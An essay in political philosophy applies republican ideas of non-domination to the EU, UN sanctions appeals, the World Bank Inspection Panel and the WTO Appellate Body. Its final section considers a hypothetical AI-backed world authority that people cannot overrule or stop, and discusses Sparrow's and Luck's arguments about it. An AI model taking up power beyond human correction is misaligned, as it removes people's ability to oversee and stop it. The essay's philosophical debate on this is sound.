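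Scharpf suggests that the two sides are using different standards. Liberals want secure individual rights and decisions that most affected interests can accept, and the Union does well on both. Republicans want citizens to govern themselves through public debate and elections, which the Union by itself hardly lets them do. Scharpf's republicanism descends from Aristotle and Rousseau and differs somewhat from Pettit's. He classes courts and dispersed power as liberal, whereas Pettit counts them as protections against domination. The Union should therefore do better by Pettit's standard than by Scharpf's republican standard, even if it still falls short.

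Scharpf also argues against judging the Union in isolation, because citizens mostly deal with their own state, which applies EU law to them, and the Union is a government of governments. A minister who took part in making a law can defend it to voters at home. Ministers cannot defend a rule this way when it comes from the Court. In 2007 the Court held that Swedish unions had acted unlawfully when they blockaded a building site to make a Latvian company sign a Swedish wage agreement. Swedish ministers had never voted for such a rule, and Swedish voters could not remove it by replacing those ministers.

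### One people or many

If the problem is that Europeans cannot vote out their common government, an obvious remedy is to give them one they can vote out. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued for a European constitution because he thought a European people could develop as national peoples had. The economist Stefan Collignon and the political scientist Ulrike Guérot have called for a European republic. Collignon reasons that goods such as a common currency belong to all the citizens they affect, so those citizens should choose the government that manages these goods. Guérot wants every European to have an equal vote. At present, Germany has one member of the European Parliament for about 870,000 people and Malta has one for about 94,000, so a Maltese vote carries roughly nine times the weight of a German one.

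Equal votes would give the Maltese about one vote in 800, which would do little to protect them if their interests regularly differed from everyone else's. Bellamy, in *A Republican Europe of States* (2019), doubts that any procedure could be fair to such a varied population and also simple enough for people to see that it was fair. He also stresses that citizens of different states have fought over generations for different pensions, schools and labour laws, and would lose some control over these if the decisions moved to Brussels. Following Pettit, he proposes instead that citizens have equal control of their own states and that those states have equal control of the rules between them.

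On this view the worst failure is inside the member countries, where voters seldom hear their parties argue about EU policy. Bellamy, in *A European Association of Democratic States*, blames this partly on the mainstream parties, which avoid the subject for fear of helping their Eurosceptic rivals. He and Sandra Kröger would let a third of the members in each of a quarter of the national parliaments propose an EU law. Opposition parties could use this power without their government's permission, so they would have something to campaign for besides staying in or leaving the EU. The proposal would supply some of the power to begin that Bohman thinks citizens need, although only members of parliament could use it.

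Bellamy calls his scheme demoicratic, a term that owes much to the political scientist Kalypso Nicolaïdis. In *European Demoicracy and Its Crisis* (2013), she counts the peoples of a demoicracy both as states and as citizens, and wants them to open their societies to each other, not just send ministers to negotiate. Her *The Idea of European Demoicracy* (2013) distinguishes horizontal domination, as when a large country pushes a small one around, from vertical domination by the centre. She admits that some of one may be necessary to curb the other.

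Her safeguards include a right to reverse the decision to join. She also draws on legal theorists who would leave open whether European or national courts have the final word. In 2020 that openness allowed Germany's constitutional court to demand reasons from the European Central Bank. The court declared that the bank had not justified a huge bond-buying programme and that the Court of Justice had been wrong to approve it. The bank supplied documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the dispute faded. In 2021 the same openness allowed Poland's constitutional tribunal, to which the governing party had irregularly appointed judges, to shield the government from review by rejecting central parts of EU law.

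Nicolaïdis concedes that a demoicracy may be unstable and temporary, and Ronzoni has suggested that such proposals collapse into either cooperation between governments or a federation. A loose union may also be too weak to protect its members from outsiders. In July 2025 the Union accepted an American tariff of 15 per cent on most of its exports and agreed to cut many of its own tariffs. A federalist could fairly question how much control Europeans gain by keeping power with national governments if doing so weakens their countries abroad.

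### Three yellow cards

National parliaments have had a formal part in EU law-making since 2009. They have eight weeks to object that a proposal violates subsidiarity, the principle that the Union should act only where countries could not achieve the aim well enough themselves. Each country has two votes, one for each chamber if its parliament has two. Under the "yellow card" procedure, the Commission must review its proposal if the objections reach a third of the votes, now 18 of 54, or a quarter in policing and criminal justice. It must then give reasons for keeping, changing or withdrawing the proposal.

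An orange card needs more than half the votes and applies only to ordinary legislation. If the Commission then persists, either 55 per cent of the governments or a majority in the European Parliament can stop the proposal.

Parliaments showed yellow cards in 2012, 2013 and 2016. The Union had 28 members on the last two occasions, and so 56 votes.

| | Proposal | Votes against | Votes needed | What the Commission did |
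|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Rules on strikes that affect cross-border business | 19 | 18 | Withdrew it |
| 2013 | A European prosecutor for fraud against the EU budget | 18 | 14 | Kept it |
| 2016 | Equal pay for workers whose employers post them abroad | 22 | 19 | Kept it |

The withdrawal is weaker evidence than it looks. The Commission's proposal was meant to settle the conflict between strikes and free trade that the Swedish case exposed. The Commission denied violating subsidiarity and said it was withdrawing the proposal because the governments and the European Parliament were unlikely to pass it. The law needed unanimity in the Council, so a single government could have blocked it even without a yellow card.

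National parliaments' objections in 2013 had less effect on the proposal for a European Public Prosecutor's Office than countries' right to stay out of it. Twenty countries set up the office in 2017, and Sweden and Hungary, whose parliaments had objected, did not take part. That was a good result for those two parliaments, but staying out works only for policies that some countries can pursue without the others.

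No member state could opt out of the rules on posted workers. Eleven countries objected, all of them in central and eastern Europe except Denmark. Many people in that region feared that the rules would price their workers out of richer markets. The law passed in 2018, and the Court refused requests from Hungary and Poland to annul it. For Swedish unions, the law partly undid the Court's 2007 ruling, which shows that legislation can sometimes correct the Court. The division between east and west is a little like the one between the two language groups in the 60-40 town. One vote does not make eastern Europeans a permanent minority, but they would have reason to worry if many votes went this way.

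National parliaments may have more influence than three yellow cards in so many years suggest, since the Commission may avoid proposals that would provoke them. But the procedure is still a poor means of contestation. A Latvian member of parliament who thought the pay rule unfair could object only that the Union was the wrong body to make it. Of Pettit's three conditions for effective contestation, the procedure least satisfies the one requiring a suitable forum, because the Commission judges objections to its own proposal. Pettit opposes letting politicians draw their own constituencies for much the same reason.

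### Greece votes no

A member state has more power than its parliament, since it can vote in the Council and threaten to leave. The Greek crisis of 2015 tested how much that power helped a country in serious trouble. In January, Greeks elected a government led by Syriza, a left-wing party that had promised to end the spending cuts required by Greece's bailout loans. Greece's main creditors were the other euro countries, the IMF and the European Central Bank (ECB). Talks failed, and in late June the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, called a referendum on the creditors' latest terms. The ECB then refused to raise the limit on emergency credit to Greek banks. The government closed the banks and let people withdraw only 60 euros a day.

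On 5 July, 61 per cent of Greek voters rejected the creditors' terms. Eight days later Tsipras accepted an agreement that was stricter in several ways. Parliament had to change pensions and sales tax within days. The government also had to get the creditors' agreement on draft laws in relevant areas before presenting them to the public or to parliament. In return, Greece could borrow up to 86 billion euros.

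The election and referendum achieved a little. In June the creditors wanted Greece to run a budget surplus, before interest payments, of 2 per cent of national income in 2016, and by August they were asking for 0.5 per cent. But the economy had weakened a lot in the meantime, partly because the banks had closed, and the creditors would probably have had to lower the target anyway.

This was also a conflict between democracies, because the creditor states had voters too. Germany's parliament voted on the loan, and a Greek referendum could not oblige Slovaks, whose wages were on average lower than Greek ones, to lend on terms they disliked. Greece had also agreed to the rules of the euro. A republican who wants each people to control its own state can hardly argue that a Greek vote should decide how Slovakia spends its money.

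The better complaint is about who controlled the rules under which these peoples met. The European Stability Mechanism, the fund that made the loan, gives members votes in proportion to their capital. Germany had about 27 per cent of the votes, enough for a veto, and Greece had less than 3. The Eurogroup, the meeting of euro finance ministers, made the main decisions. Bellamy criticises it as an informal body that parliaments barely scrutinise. Courts have little power over it either. Depositors who had lost money in a similar bailout of Cyprus tried to sue the Eurogroup, but the Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that it was not an EU institution and so could not be liable. They could sue only the institutions that had carried out the ministers' decisions.

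The central bank's decision is a clearer case of interference than the terms of the loan. Greek banks already depended on its credit, so capping it during a bank run took away an option that depositors had. The central bank could say that its rules forbade lending to banks that might be insolvent. Even if that was right, Greeks could not test it in the days the banks had, because a lawsuit would have taken years.

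Greece also had the right to withdraw from the Union, as every member does, but the treaties contain no procedure for giving up the euro alone. Leaving the euro would have converted Greek savings into a weaker currency while many debts stayed in euros. By July the German finance ministry was raising the possibility itself, suggesting in a paper that Greece take a "time-out" from the euro of at least five years. Greece's creditors could now threaten it with exit, the option that was supposed to protect a member from domination.

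Britain, which had its own currency and needed no loan, voted to leave the Union in 2016 and left in 2020. Bellamy thinks leaving gave the British less control, because other countries' decisions still affect them but they no longer have a vote on them. The clearest case is Northern Ireland, which still applies many EU rules on goods although its voters elect nobody to the European Parliament. So even a fairly strong country that is able to leave may not be free of the Union's power afterwards.

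### One person against the Union

The rule that kept the Kenyan and Fijian families out of court in 2021 dates from 1963, when a German clementine importer, Plaumann, challenged a Commission decision that kept the import duty high. The Court held that a person could challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it affected them because of something that set them apart from everyone else. Plaumann did not meet this test because anyone could start importing clementines. Under this test, a measure becomes harder for anyone to challenge as it harms more people.

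Governments relaxed the test for standing in 2009 for some lesser measures, but not for legislation. When Inuit hunters and their organisations tried to overturn an EU ban on trade in seal products, the Court held in 2013 that the ban was legislation, so the old test applied and most of them had no standing.

The usual alternative is to challenge an EU law through a national court, as the importer in Rotterdam who pays the carbon border charge can do. For example, a 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to store records of nearly everyone's communications. An Irish campaign group and more than 11,000 Austrians challenged it in their national courts, which referred the question to the Court of Justice. In 2014, eight years after the Irish case began, the Court struck down the entire directive. People may be unable to bring such a challenge if there is no national measure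 to contest, and a national judge who sees no problem with the EU law can decline to refer the question.

These cases all concern existing laws. To ask for a new one, citizens can organise a European Citizens' Initiative, which needs a million signatures, including a minimum number in each of at least seven countries. More than ten had succeeded by the end of 2025. An early one about water led to better rules on access to drinking water. Another gathered about 1.4 million signatures against keeping farm animals in cages. The Commission promised a law by the end of 2023, but it missed the deadline and was taken to court.

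An initiative called My Voice, My Choice asked the Union to help pay for abortions for women who cannot get one in their own country. The European Parliament supported it in December 2025. The Commission replied in February 2026 that governments could use an existing social fund, and did not propose a new law. The Court had confirmed in 2019 that the Commission need not act on an initiative, however many people sign. A million citizens can therefore start a discussion at the European level, which is more than most global bodies allow, but the Commission still decides whether to put a bill before the legislature.

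People can complain about officials to the European Ombudsman without a lawyer or a fee. According to the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the office handled 3,490 complaints that year, 54 per cent more than in 2024, apparently in part because AI tools had started recommending the office. Nearly two-thirds of the complaints were outside its mandate, and 480 led to an inquiry. The office closed 405 inquiries. In 255 of them, the institution settled the matter or there was at least a partial solution, and in 17 the office found maladministration. The average inquiry took five months, far less than a court case.

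The European Ombudsman serves people well when they are waiting for a document or for payment of a bill. The office's proposals are not binding, as The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads* notes, but institutions responded satisfactorily to 72 per cent of those in cases closed in 2024. The merits of legislation, however, are outside the office's remit. In November 2025 the Ombudsman found that the Commission had broken its own rules on evidence and consultation when it prepared several urgent proposals, including one to relax companies' duties to report on sustainability. Her recommendations concerned how the Commission should prepare such proposals in future, so critics who wanted to stop the policy itself had to look elsewhere.

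### Protection from one's own government

For some citizens, the Union is more a possible protector than a threat. In 2018 Poland's government lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which would have removed about a third of them unless the president chose to let them stay. Judges who need a politician's favour to keep their jobs are subject to arbitrary power, and so are the citizens who rely on those judges. The Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the law, and the judges went back to work.

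The Court was too slow to help the Central European University in Budapest. Hungary passed a law in 2017 that made it almost impossible for the university to keep awarding its American degrees there. By the time the Court ruled against Hungary in 2020, most of the teaching had moved to Vienna.

The treaties also allow governments to suspend the voting rights of a member that seriously and persistently violates democratic values. All the other members must first agree that it has done so, and Poland and Hungary promised to protect each other. Governments then turned to EU funding, and since 2021 a qualified majority of them has been able to suspend payments to a member whose failures in the rule of law threaten the EU budget. Hungary and Poland asked the Court to annul this conditionality rule and lost. In December 2022 the Council froze 6.3 billion euros of Hungary's funds.

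In both Greece and Hungary, other countries withheld money until the government changed its laws, but republicans can still distinguish the cases. The Greek conditions told an elected parliament what to do about pensions and taxes, which citizens normally decide for themselves. The Hungarian conditions mainly concerned corruption and the independence of investigators and courts, which helps citizens keep control of whoever governs them. Hungary could also challenge the rule before a court. Finally, the Union comes closer than a single foreign power would to the joint action on established standards that Pettit allows.

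The worry about the Commission's discretion remains. In December 2023 the Commission released about 10 billion euros that it had withheld from Hungary under separate conditions. It did so the day before a summit at which Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, stopped blocking membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said Hungary had earned the money by reforming its courts, but the European Parliament disagreed and sued. In February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to 137 billion euros, although most of the new Polish government's reforms were still only promises. Officials who can decide how much reform is enough have a great deal of power over a country that needs the money, even if their aims are good.

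In October 2023, Poles voted out the government that had attacked the courts. Pressure from the Union had helped keep some independent judges in place until then, but it could not have replaced the election. Such pressure may do less for people whose government has already made elections so unfair that it cannot lose.

### From Europe to the world

In some respects, the European Union's members are no more equal than the countries of the world. Germany has about 19 per cent of the Union's people and 24 per cent of its economy, while India has about 18 per cent of the world's people and the United States has about a quarter of the world's economy. Germany still loses votes and court cases, and it usually complies with the results. Differences in size therefore need not, by themselves, prevent a common legal order from working.

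No EU member could realistically use force against the others, or leave without serious harm to itself. The Union also admits only democracies. A world body would have to either exclude a large part of humanity or admit states whose citizens do not control their governments. Two of the Union's 28 governments were enough to disable its main sanction against authoritarian members. A world body with a similar rule would probably never be able to impose such a sanction.

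The Union also gives little reason to hope for a world parliament. In *Is There a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?* (2004), Moravcsik cites Robert Dahl's view that international organisations cover too large an area for direct democratic deliberation. Europeans have elected their parliament since 1979, but turnout stayed below half from 1999 until 2019, when it reached 51 per cent, and Scharpf found hardly any Europe-wide media or party competition after thirty years. Elections may eventually create a common public, but one has been slow to form even in Europe, which is fairly small and rich.

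Courts have adapted better to supranational authority. The Union has no army and few police, and its law works largely because national judges apply it, send difficult questions to the Court of Justice, and occasionally refuse to accept the answer. A world authority would need independent outside courts willing to do the same. The Court of Justice itself acted as such a court in the Kadi judgments on UN sanctions.

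## How well appeals against global bodies have worked

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, found out in October 2001 that the UN Security Council had put him on a list of people it linked to al-Qaida. Every UN member had to freeze his money. Nobody had heard his side or shown him any evidence. Only a government could ask for his name to be removed, and all 15 members of the committee that kept the list, the same 15 as on the Council, had to agree.

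Kadi could not vote out anyone on that committee. Most people who deal with global bodies have no such vote either, so cases like his are a fair test of whether contestation works without elections.

Some lawyers looked for a remedy in the rules that countries apply to their own officials. A citizen can usually make a tax office explain a decision and have someone else review it, even though tax inspectors are unelected. In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) found that global bodies were starting to follow similar rules, though in a scattered way that few people had noticed. Under these rules, which they called global administrative law, a regulator should be open about its work, hear objections, give reasons and allow review. These duties are close to the shared reasons, voice and forum that Pettit requires for effective contestation.

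Kingsbury and colleagues recognise that such rules could serve several purposes, including making an agency's staff follow the wishes of the governments that set it up, protecting rights, and making global government more democratic. Rules that served only the first purpose would not have helped Kadi, because the governments themselves had decided to list him.

### The Security Council's blacklist

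Kadi could not sue the Security Council, so he challenged the regulation the European Union had passed to carry out the freeze. He lost in 2005, when the EU's lower court held that it had almost no power to review measures the UN Charter obliged governments to take. The Court of Justice disagreed in 2008, holding that EU regulations must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a Security Council decision. This one did not, because nobody had told Kadi the case against him. The court did not claim any power over the Council's decision itself.

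The court gave the EU three months to put this right. The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of reasons that it had obtained from the UN committee, considered his reply and listed him again. He sued again and won in 2010. The Court of Justice upheld that result in July 2013, saying that the EU had to support at least one of the reasons with evidence and had produced none. The UN had already removed him from its list in October 2012. The United States kept him on its own list until 2014.

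After the 2008 judgment, European governments still had a UN duty to freeze assets, but the court might stop them from carrying it out. In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from people and organisations on the list. At first the Ombudsperson could only report to the committee, and any one member could still keep a name on the list. Since 2011 a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to reject it or one of them takes the question to the full Council. Kadi was removed from the list through this procedure. The European judges had no authority over the Council, but their refusal to enforce its list without review gave its members a strong reason to create a review process.

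Anyone on the list of people and groups linked to al-Qaida or Islamic State can apply to the Ombudsperson for removal, with or without a lawyer. The Ombudsperson asks governments for information, interviews the applicant, and writes a report on whether there is still a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. Since 2024, applicants have received this report with only the security-sensitive parts blacked out.

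Most applicants have succeeded. By March 2025 the committee had granted 72 of the 105 cases it had decided, according to the Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). Earlier totals (Office of the Ombudsperson, 2016, 2020) allow a breakdown by period.

| | Cases decided | Requests granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to July 2016 | 62 | 50 | 81% |
| July 2016 to 2020 | 21 | 12 | 57% |
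| 2020 to March 2025 | 22 | 10 | 45% |

At least one more applicant succeeded in June 2025, as Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025) records.

A case takes more than a year. The Ombudsperson sent Lionel Dumont's request to the committee in December 2023 and finished the report on it ten months later, and Dumont came off the list in February 2025. The UN's shortage of cash has made delays worse. In one case the office could not pay for the Ombudsperson to travel to an interview on time, and slower translation has held up new requests and finished reports. The Ombudsperson, Richard Malanjum, worked as a consultant whose contract depended on the budget. In March 2025 he gave notice that he would leave that October. The committee had no chair at the time and had none again the following winter, as the UN Security Council's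 *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026) shows.

The Office of the Ombudsperson has never reviewed the UN Security Council's original decision to put someone on the sanctions list. It considers only whether the information available now justifies keeping the person on the list (Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024). A successful applicant regains access to his bank account but gets no finding that the Council wronged him. Even if many requests succeeded, the Council could still list the next person without hearing from him.

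Governments have other ways to get a name removed. In November 2025 the Security Council itself took Syria's president off the list, as VisionFund (2025) reported. He had once led al-Qaida's Syrian branch, the Nusra Front, so the Council was probably not correcting a mistake. It wanted to help Syria's economy recover and had to deal with him. In October 2026 the committee removed three more men at the request of the state that had proposed listing them, according to Mr. Sanctions' *UNSC removes 3 from ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida sanctions* (2026). Two had been listed as regional leaders of the Nusra Front.

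People on the UN's other sanctions lists cannot go to the Ombudsperson. They have a "focal point", an official who can talk to them and collect information under a 2024 reform. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Approves More Transparent Procedures for People, Entities to Get Off Sanctions* reports that the sanctions committee must now give them reasons but still makes the decision. Their recourse is roughly the same as that of people on the al-Qaida list in 2010.

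### Complaints about World Bank projects

In the 1980s the World Bank lent India money for the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada river, whose reservoir would flood the homes of well over 100,000 people. After years of protest, the Bank commissioned an independent review, which found in 1992 that the Bank had broken its own resettlement rules. India gave up the rest of the loan in 1993 and finished the dam without it. Later that year the Bank's Board, on which governments have votes roughly in proportion to their capital, created the Inspection Panel. Urgewald's *CSO Statement on Merger The demise of Accountability at the WBG* (2026), a protest letter from campaign groups, credits the people the Bank was supposed to serve with forcing it to create the Panel.

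Two or more people in a borrowing country can complain to the World Bank's Inspection Panel, without their government's permission, that the Bank has harmed them, or is likely to, by breaking its own policies. The Bank's management must reply. The Panel then recommends whether to investigate, but the Board decides. In April 2026 the Board accepted the Panel's advice to investigate a cyclone recovery project in Mozambique and not to investigate an emissions project in Indonesia.

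The Panel cannot stop a project or award compensation. If it finds that the Bank broke its rules, management draws up an action plan for the Board to approve. Management then reports on its own progress twice a year, as the World Bank's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025) sets out. Since 2020 the Board has been able to ask the Panel to check that progress, but complainants have no right to require a check.

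The World Bank's Inspection Panel has received 186 complaints since 1994, 52 of them from Africa (ovr.news, *World Bank Considers Complaint System Changes*, 2026). That is about six a year, while the Bank approves hundreds of loans and grants annually. Roughly a quarter of complaints have led to a full investigation. In the 2025 financial year, the Panel received eight requests and registered six (Inspection Panel, *Agility and Resilience During Change*). These figures don't measure how many people got their land or livelihoods back, so individual cases are a better guide to what the Panel achieves.

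One of the World Bank Inspection Panel's best results came in Phnom Penh. In 2008 a company began filling in Boeung Kak lake, and about 4,000 families around it faced eviction. A Bank project that was supposed to help Cambodians get title to their land had passed them over. Residents complained in 2009, and the Panel upheld much of what they said. When Cambodia's government would not negotiate with the residents, the Bank stopped making new loans to the country. In August 2011 the prime minister granted about 12 hectares to the families who were still there, but more than 3,000 families had already left.

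The Panel could do less when the borrower was China. In 1999 China wanted a Bank loan to help move about 58,000 poor farmers into a part of Qinghai province where Tibetans and Mongols lived. The Panel's report was highly critical, and in 2000 the Board refused to go ahead on management's proposed terms. China withdrew its request and said it would pay for the project itself. As with the dam in India, the complaint kept the Bank out of the project but left local people facing a government that no longer needed the Bank's approval.

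The Panel therefore gives people some control over the Bank, but it gives them influence over their own government only if that government needs the Bank's money. Republicans can defend the Bank's pressure on Cambodia much as they can defend the EU's pressure on Hungary, but the residents of Boeung Kak could only ask for that pressure, not direct it.

The Panel's future depends on the Board, and the people who use the Panel have no vote on whether it survives. In March 2026 a task force published a draft report on merging the World Bank Group's complaint bodies. When the Board was about to decide on 26 May, Urgewald and other groups wrote to reject both the outcome and the process behind it. The Panel was still registering complaints in June, including one about a river project in Tanzania.

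### Trade rulings without a court of appeal

Only governments can bring a case at the World Trade Organization, so an exporter or a worker must first persuade a government to act. But until 2019, a government that brought a case had an unusually strong right to a ruling. A panel heard the dispute, and the losing side could appeal to an Appellate Body of seven judges, three of whom sat on each case. The final ruling took effect unless every member voted to reject it, including the government that had won, so even the United States and the EU could not block rulings against them.

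Appointing a judge to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body required every member's agreement, and the United States began withholding its own in 2017. As judges' terms ran out, their number fell below three in December 2019, and the Appellate Body could take no more cases. The United States says the judges went beyond their mandate, and RFD News' *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* lists rulings against US cotton subsidies among American grievances. The policy has continued through changes of president, and Howse, in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, points out that Joe Biden's administration did not reverse Donald Trump's policy.

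The block has also weakened the panels. A panel's ruling has no legal force while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can appeal to a body with no members and wait indefinitely. Indonesia did this in 2022, after losing a case about its ban on exporting nickel ore. The United States did it in February 2026, appealing a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits at the same meeting where it refused, for the 95th time, to let members start choosing judges (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). Whoever loses Russia's case against the EU's carbon border charge could do the same.

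The Appellate Body was still paralysed in mid-2026. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the United States repeated that members had not dealt with its fundamental concerns. On 23 June it blocked a request from 130 members for the 98th time, Kanth reports in *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (2026). The European Union complained in *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026) that the WTO has not guaranteed its members a binding decision with a right of appeal since December 2019.

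The EU, China, Japan, Brazil and several dozen others have agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators instead. In the first such appeal, in 2022, the arbitrators ruled mostly for the EU in a dispute over Colombia's duties on frozen chips. The arrangement shows that states can rebuild a review procedure without the strongest member, the United States, but it binds only those that join.

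The American complaint has some merit. Only a unanimous membership could overturn the Appellate Body's rulings, which in practice meant nobody could, so Bellamy's worry about judges with the last word applies to these judges too. The United States could have pressed for a way to let, say, three-quarters of members correct a ruling. Instead it blocked every appointment, so one member controlled whether the court existed and the 130 that wanted it back could not restore it.

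### What success rates leave out

Governments that bring WTO cases win on at least one point in about nine out of ten panel rulings. This rate is not evidence that panels favour complainants, because governments rarely spend years on cases they expect to lose, and many disputes settle before a panel rules. The falling rate at the Ombudsperson's office is just as hard to interpret. Governments may have become more reluctant to remove people from the list, or may be listing people more carefully. The earliest applicants may also have had the strongest cases, since governments had added many names in a hurry after the attacks of September 2001.

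The rate also leaves out everyone who never applied. Suppose the committee has wrongly listed 100 people. If 20 of them hear about the Ombudsperson and apply, and 16 succeed, the office has a success rate of 80 per cent but has helped 16 per cent of the people who needed it. The real share is unknown, but Malanjum thought too few people on the list knew about his office, and that this could explain why so few applied. Nobody applied between late March and late September 2024. Some villagers know about the World Bank's Panel but fear what their government might do if they complained, and many who do complain ask the Panel to keep their names secret.

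Winning may also change little. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 100,000 people, complained in 2003 that American restrictions on online gambling broke WTO rules. It won, and in 2007 arbitrators let it withhold trade benefits worth 21 million dollars a year until the United States complied. But a small island that taxes American goods mostly raises its own prices, and the United States has never satisfied Antigua. Brazil won its case over cotton subsidies, and its market was large enough for retaliation to hurt the United States. The United States kept much of the subsidy programme for years and paid Brazil's cotton industry instead, including 300 million dollars in 2014 to end the dispute. Both countries won their cases, and Pettit's imbalance problem explains their different outcomes better than anything in the rulings.

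Some of the most important effects may not appear in the figures. World Bank staff have spoken of "panel-proofing" a project, which means preparing it to survive an inspection. If that leads to a proper resettlement plan, the Panel has helped villagers who never complained, as Pettit would expect of a good editor. But panel-proofing can also mean more paperwork, or avoiding poor and difficult districts where something is likely to go wrong.

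### Who can switch an appeal off

The Ombudsperson's procedure comes closest of these to giving an individual control over a decision. Applicants can start it alone, they receive reasons for the outcome, and inaction by the committee works in their favour. But people on the list cannot challenge the criteria for listing or help decide whether the list should exist. The Inspection Panel usually gives people only a hearing, though they have had more influence when the Bank was willing to withhold money. The Appellate Body once gave governments real control over how other governments treated their trade, but it gave individuals nothing directly.

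Pettit requires a form of control that does not depend on the goodwill of those in power. None of the three procedures provides it, because the states they are supposed to restrain can shut them down or deprive them of resources. A single WTO member was able to stop the appointment of judges. Rich countries hold most of the votes on the World Bank's Board, which can reorganise the Panel. The Ombudsperson's office has survived, but a shortage of travel money and translators delayed its cases without anyone having to vote against the office.

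The Security Council had not created the court that helped Kadi, the EU's Court of Justice, and could not abolish it, cut its budget or refuse to replace its judges. This is probably why a few European judgments achieved what years of criticism within the UN had not. The protection was incomplete because the court could free only assets within the EU. It also depended on the EU being too important for the Council to ignore, and the same ruling from a court in a small country might have changed nothing at the UN.

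Better design could make an appeal body harder to disable. Judges of the International Court of Justice stay in office until they are replaced, so the court keeps its judges even if appointments are deadlocked. The WTO's rules had no such guarantee, and one of the United States' complaints was that judges had finished cases after their terms expired. A rule like the International Court's would stop a strong state from preventing a ruling by blocking appointments, though the state could still openly defy the ruling. By contrast, the Ombudsperson's mandate ends on 17 June 2027 unless the Security Council extends it again, as the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024) confirms. Any of the five permanent members can veto an extension.

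## Whether a benevolent AI-backed authority would dominate

Because governments disable the bodies that are supposed to restrain them, some people might want an authority that no government could disable. If it governed well, the only obvious republican objection would be that the people under it could not disable it either.

An AI-backed authority is a governing body whose decisions or enforcement depend on AI systems far more capable than the people it governs. In the hardest case for republicans, such an authority rules the whole world, always serves people's interests, and can defeat any attempt to overrule it.

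Ethiopia opened a huge dam on the Blue Nile in 2025. Egypt gets nearly all its fresh water from the Nile and fears for its supply in a drought. In a hypothetical case, an AI-backed authority runs the dam. It forecasts rain months ahead and shares out the water so well that Ethiopians and Egyptians both do better than they would under any treaty their governments could have agreed. Neither government could seize the gates. The authority handles fishing, tax and climate policy equally well everywhere else.

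A kind master or a benevolent despot might grow cruel, or die and leave a worse heir. The example of a benevolent AI-backed authority rules this out. If its rule is still objectionable, the objection must be to the uncontrolled power itself.

### Humanity as a pet

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people living under such an AI would be its slaves. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if computers got control, people who were lucky might become their pets. Researchers who worry about this mostly look for ways to make AI friendly, but Sparrow objects that the pets of kind owners are still pets. His argument runs roughly as follows, adapted from *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024), a detailed reply to Sparrow.

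1. People should want to be free.
2. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
3. A superintelligent AI would have that power over everyone, even if it were friendly.
4. So people should not want even a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.

Most objections concern the third premise. A friendly AI would presumably interfere only for people's good, and Pettit's 1997 book treated power as arbitrary when nothing forced it to follow people's interests as they judged them. Sparrow answers that nothing would force a friendly AI to do so. It would follow people's interests because it wanted to, and they would lose their freedom as soon as it wanted something else. On his account, power that serves people is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it.

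Sparrow agrees that AI can be a useful tool for asking people what they want and then doing it, as a civil service carries out the policy of ministers. But he thinks the powerful must be "hostage to reason", meaning that they have to listen and that people can stop them when the reasons they give fail to convince. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so it would consult people only for as long as it chose to. Sparrow adopts this assumption without defending it, and his argument would fail against an AI that people could really stop.

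A third possibility is that engineers could build the AI so that it never wanted to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case stretches republican ideas about liberty to their limits. He argues that even if the AI were certain never to want to harm people, it could still do so if it did want to, which leaves them at its mercy. Freedom would require that it could not harm them, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that something so limited would count as an agent. Luck replies that most people cannot want to torture a child for fun, yet we still consider them agents. That seems right, but Sparrow makes a better point when he says that fixing the AI's motives would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of what is good for people.

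Sparrow expects people to pander to a friendly AI, as dogs try to please their owners, and treats this as a sign of domination. This expectation does not fit the authority on the Nile very well, because flattery works on a master who is vain or moody, while an authority that always served people's interests would treat flatterers and rebels alike. People who understood this would have no reason to fear it or defer to it, so they might seem secure by Pettit's eyeball test. The authority does less well on the tough-luck test, because an Egyptian farmer who got less water one spring would have had no share in controlling the system that decided it. Pettit puts control ahead of security when an arrangement provides only one of them.

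### God, parents and a planned atrocity

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, has said that he would like people to be the family pet. Luck points out that a lot depends on whether he is right to want this. If life as a pet is bad, and is the best that superintelligence can offer, people can decide against it without working out how likely the worse outcomes are. Similarly, most people accept the risk of a plane crash because they will probably arrive safely, but if the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived, they could decide to stay at home without knowing the odds of a crash.

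Luck largely accepts that a friendly AI would dominate people, but asks whether this would be so bad. Sparrow's argument works just as well with God in place of the AI. Luck borrows a minimal definition of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne: an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free agent, who is therefore perfectly good. Such a God might mean well, listen to people and be unable to want anything evil, but could still interfere with anyone, and nobody could remove God from power. If Sparrow is right, people should hope that God does not exist. Anyone who hopes that God does exist, believer or not, has to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

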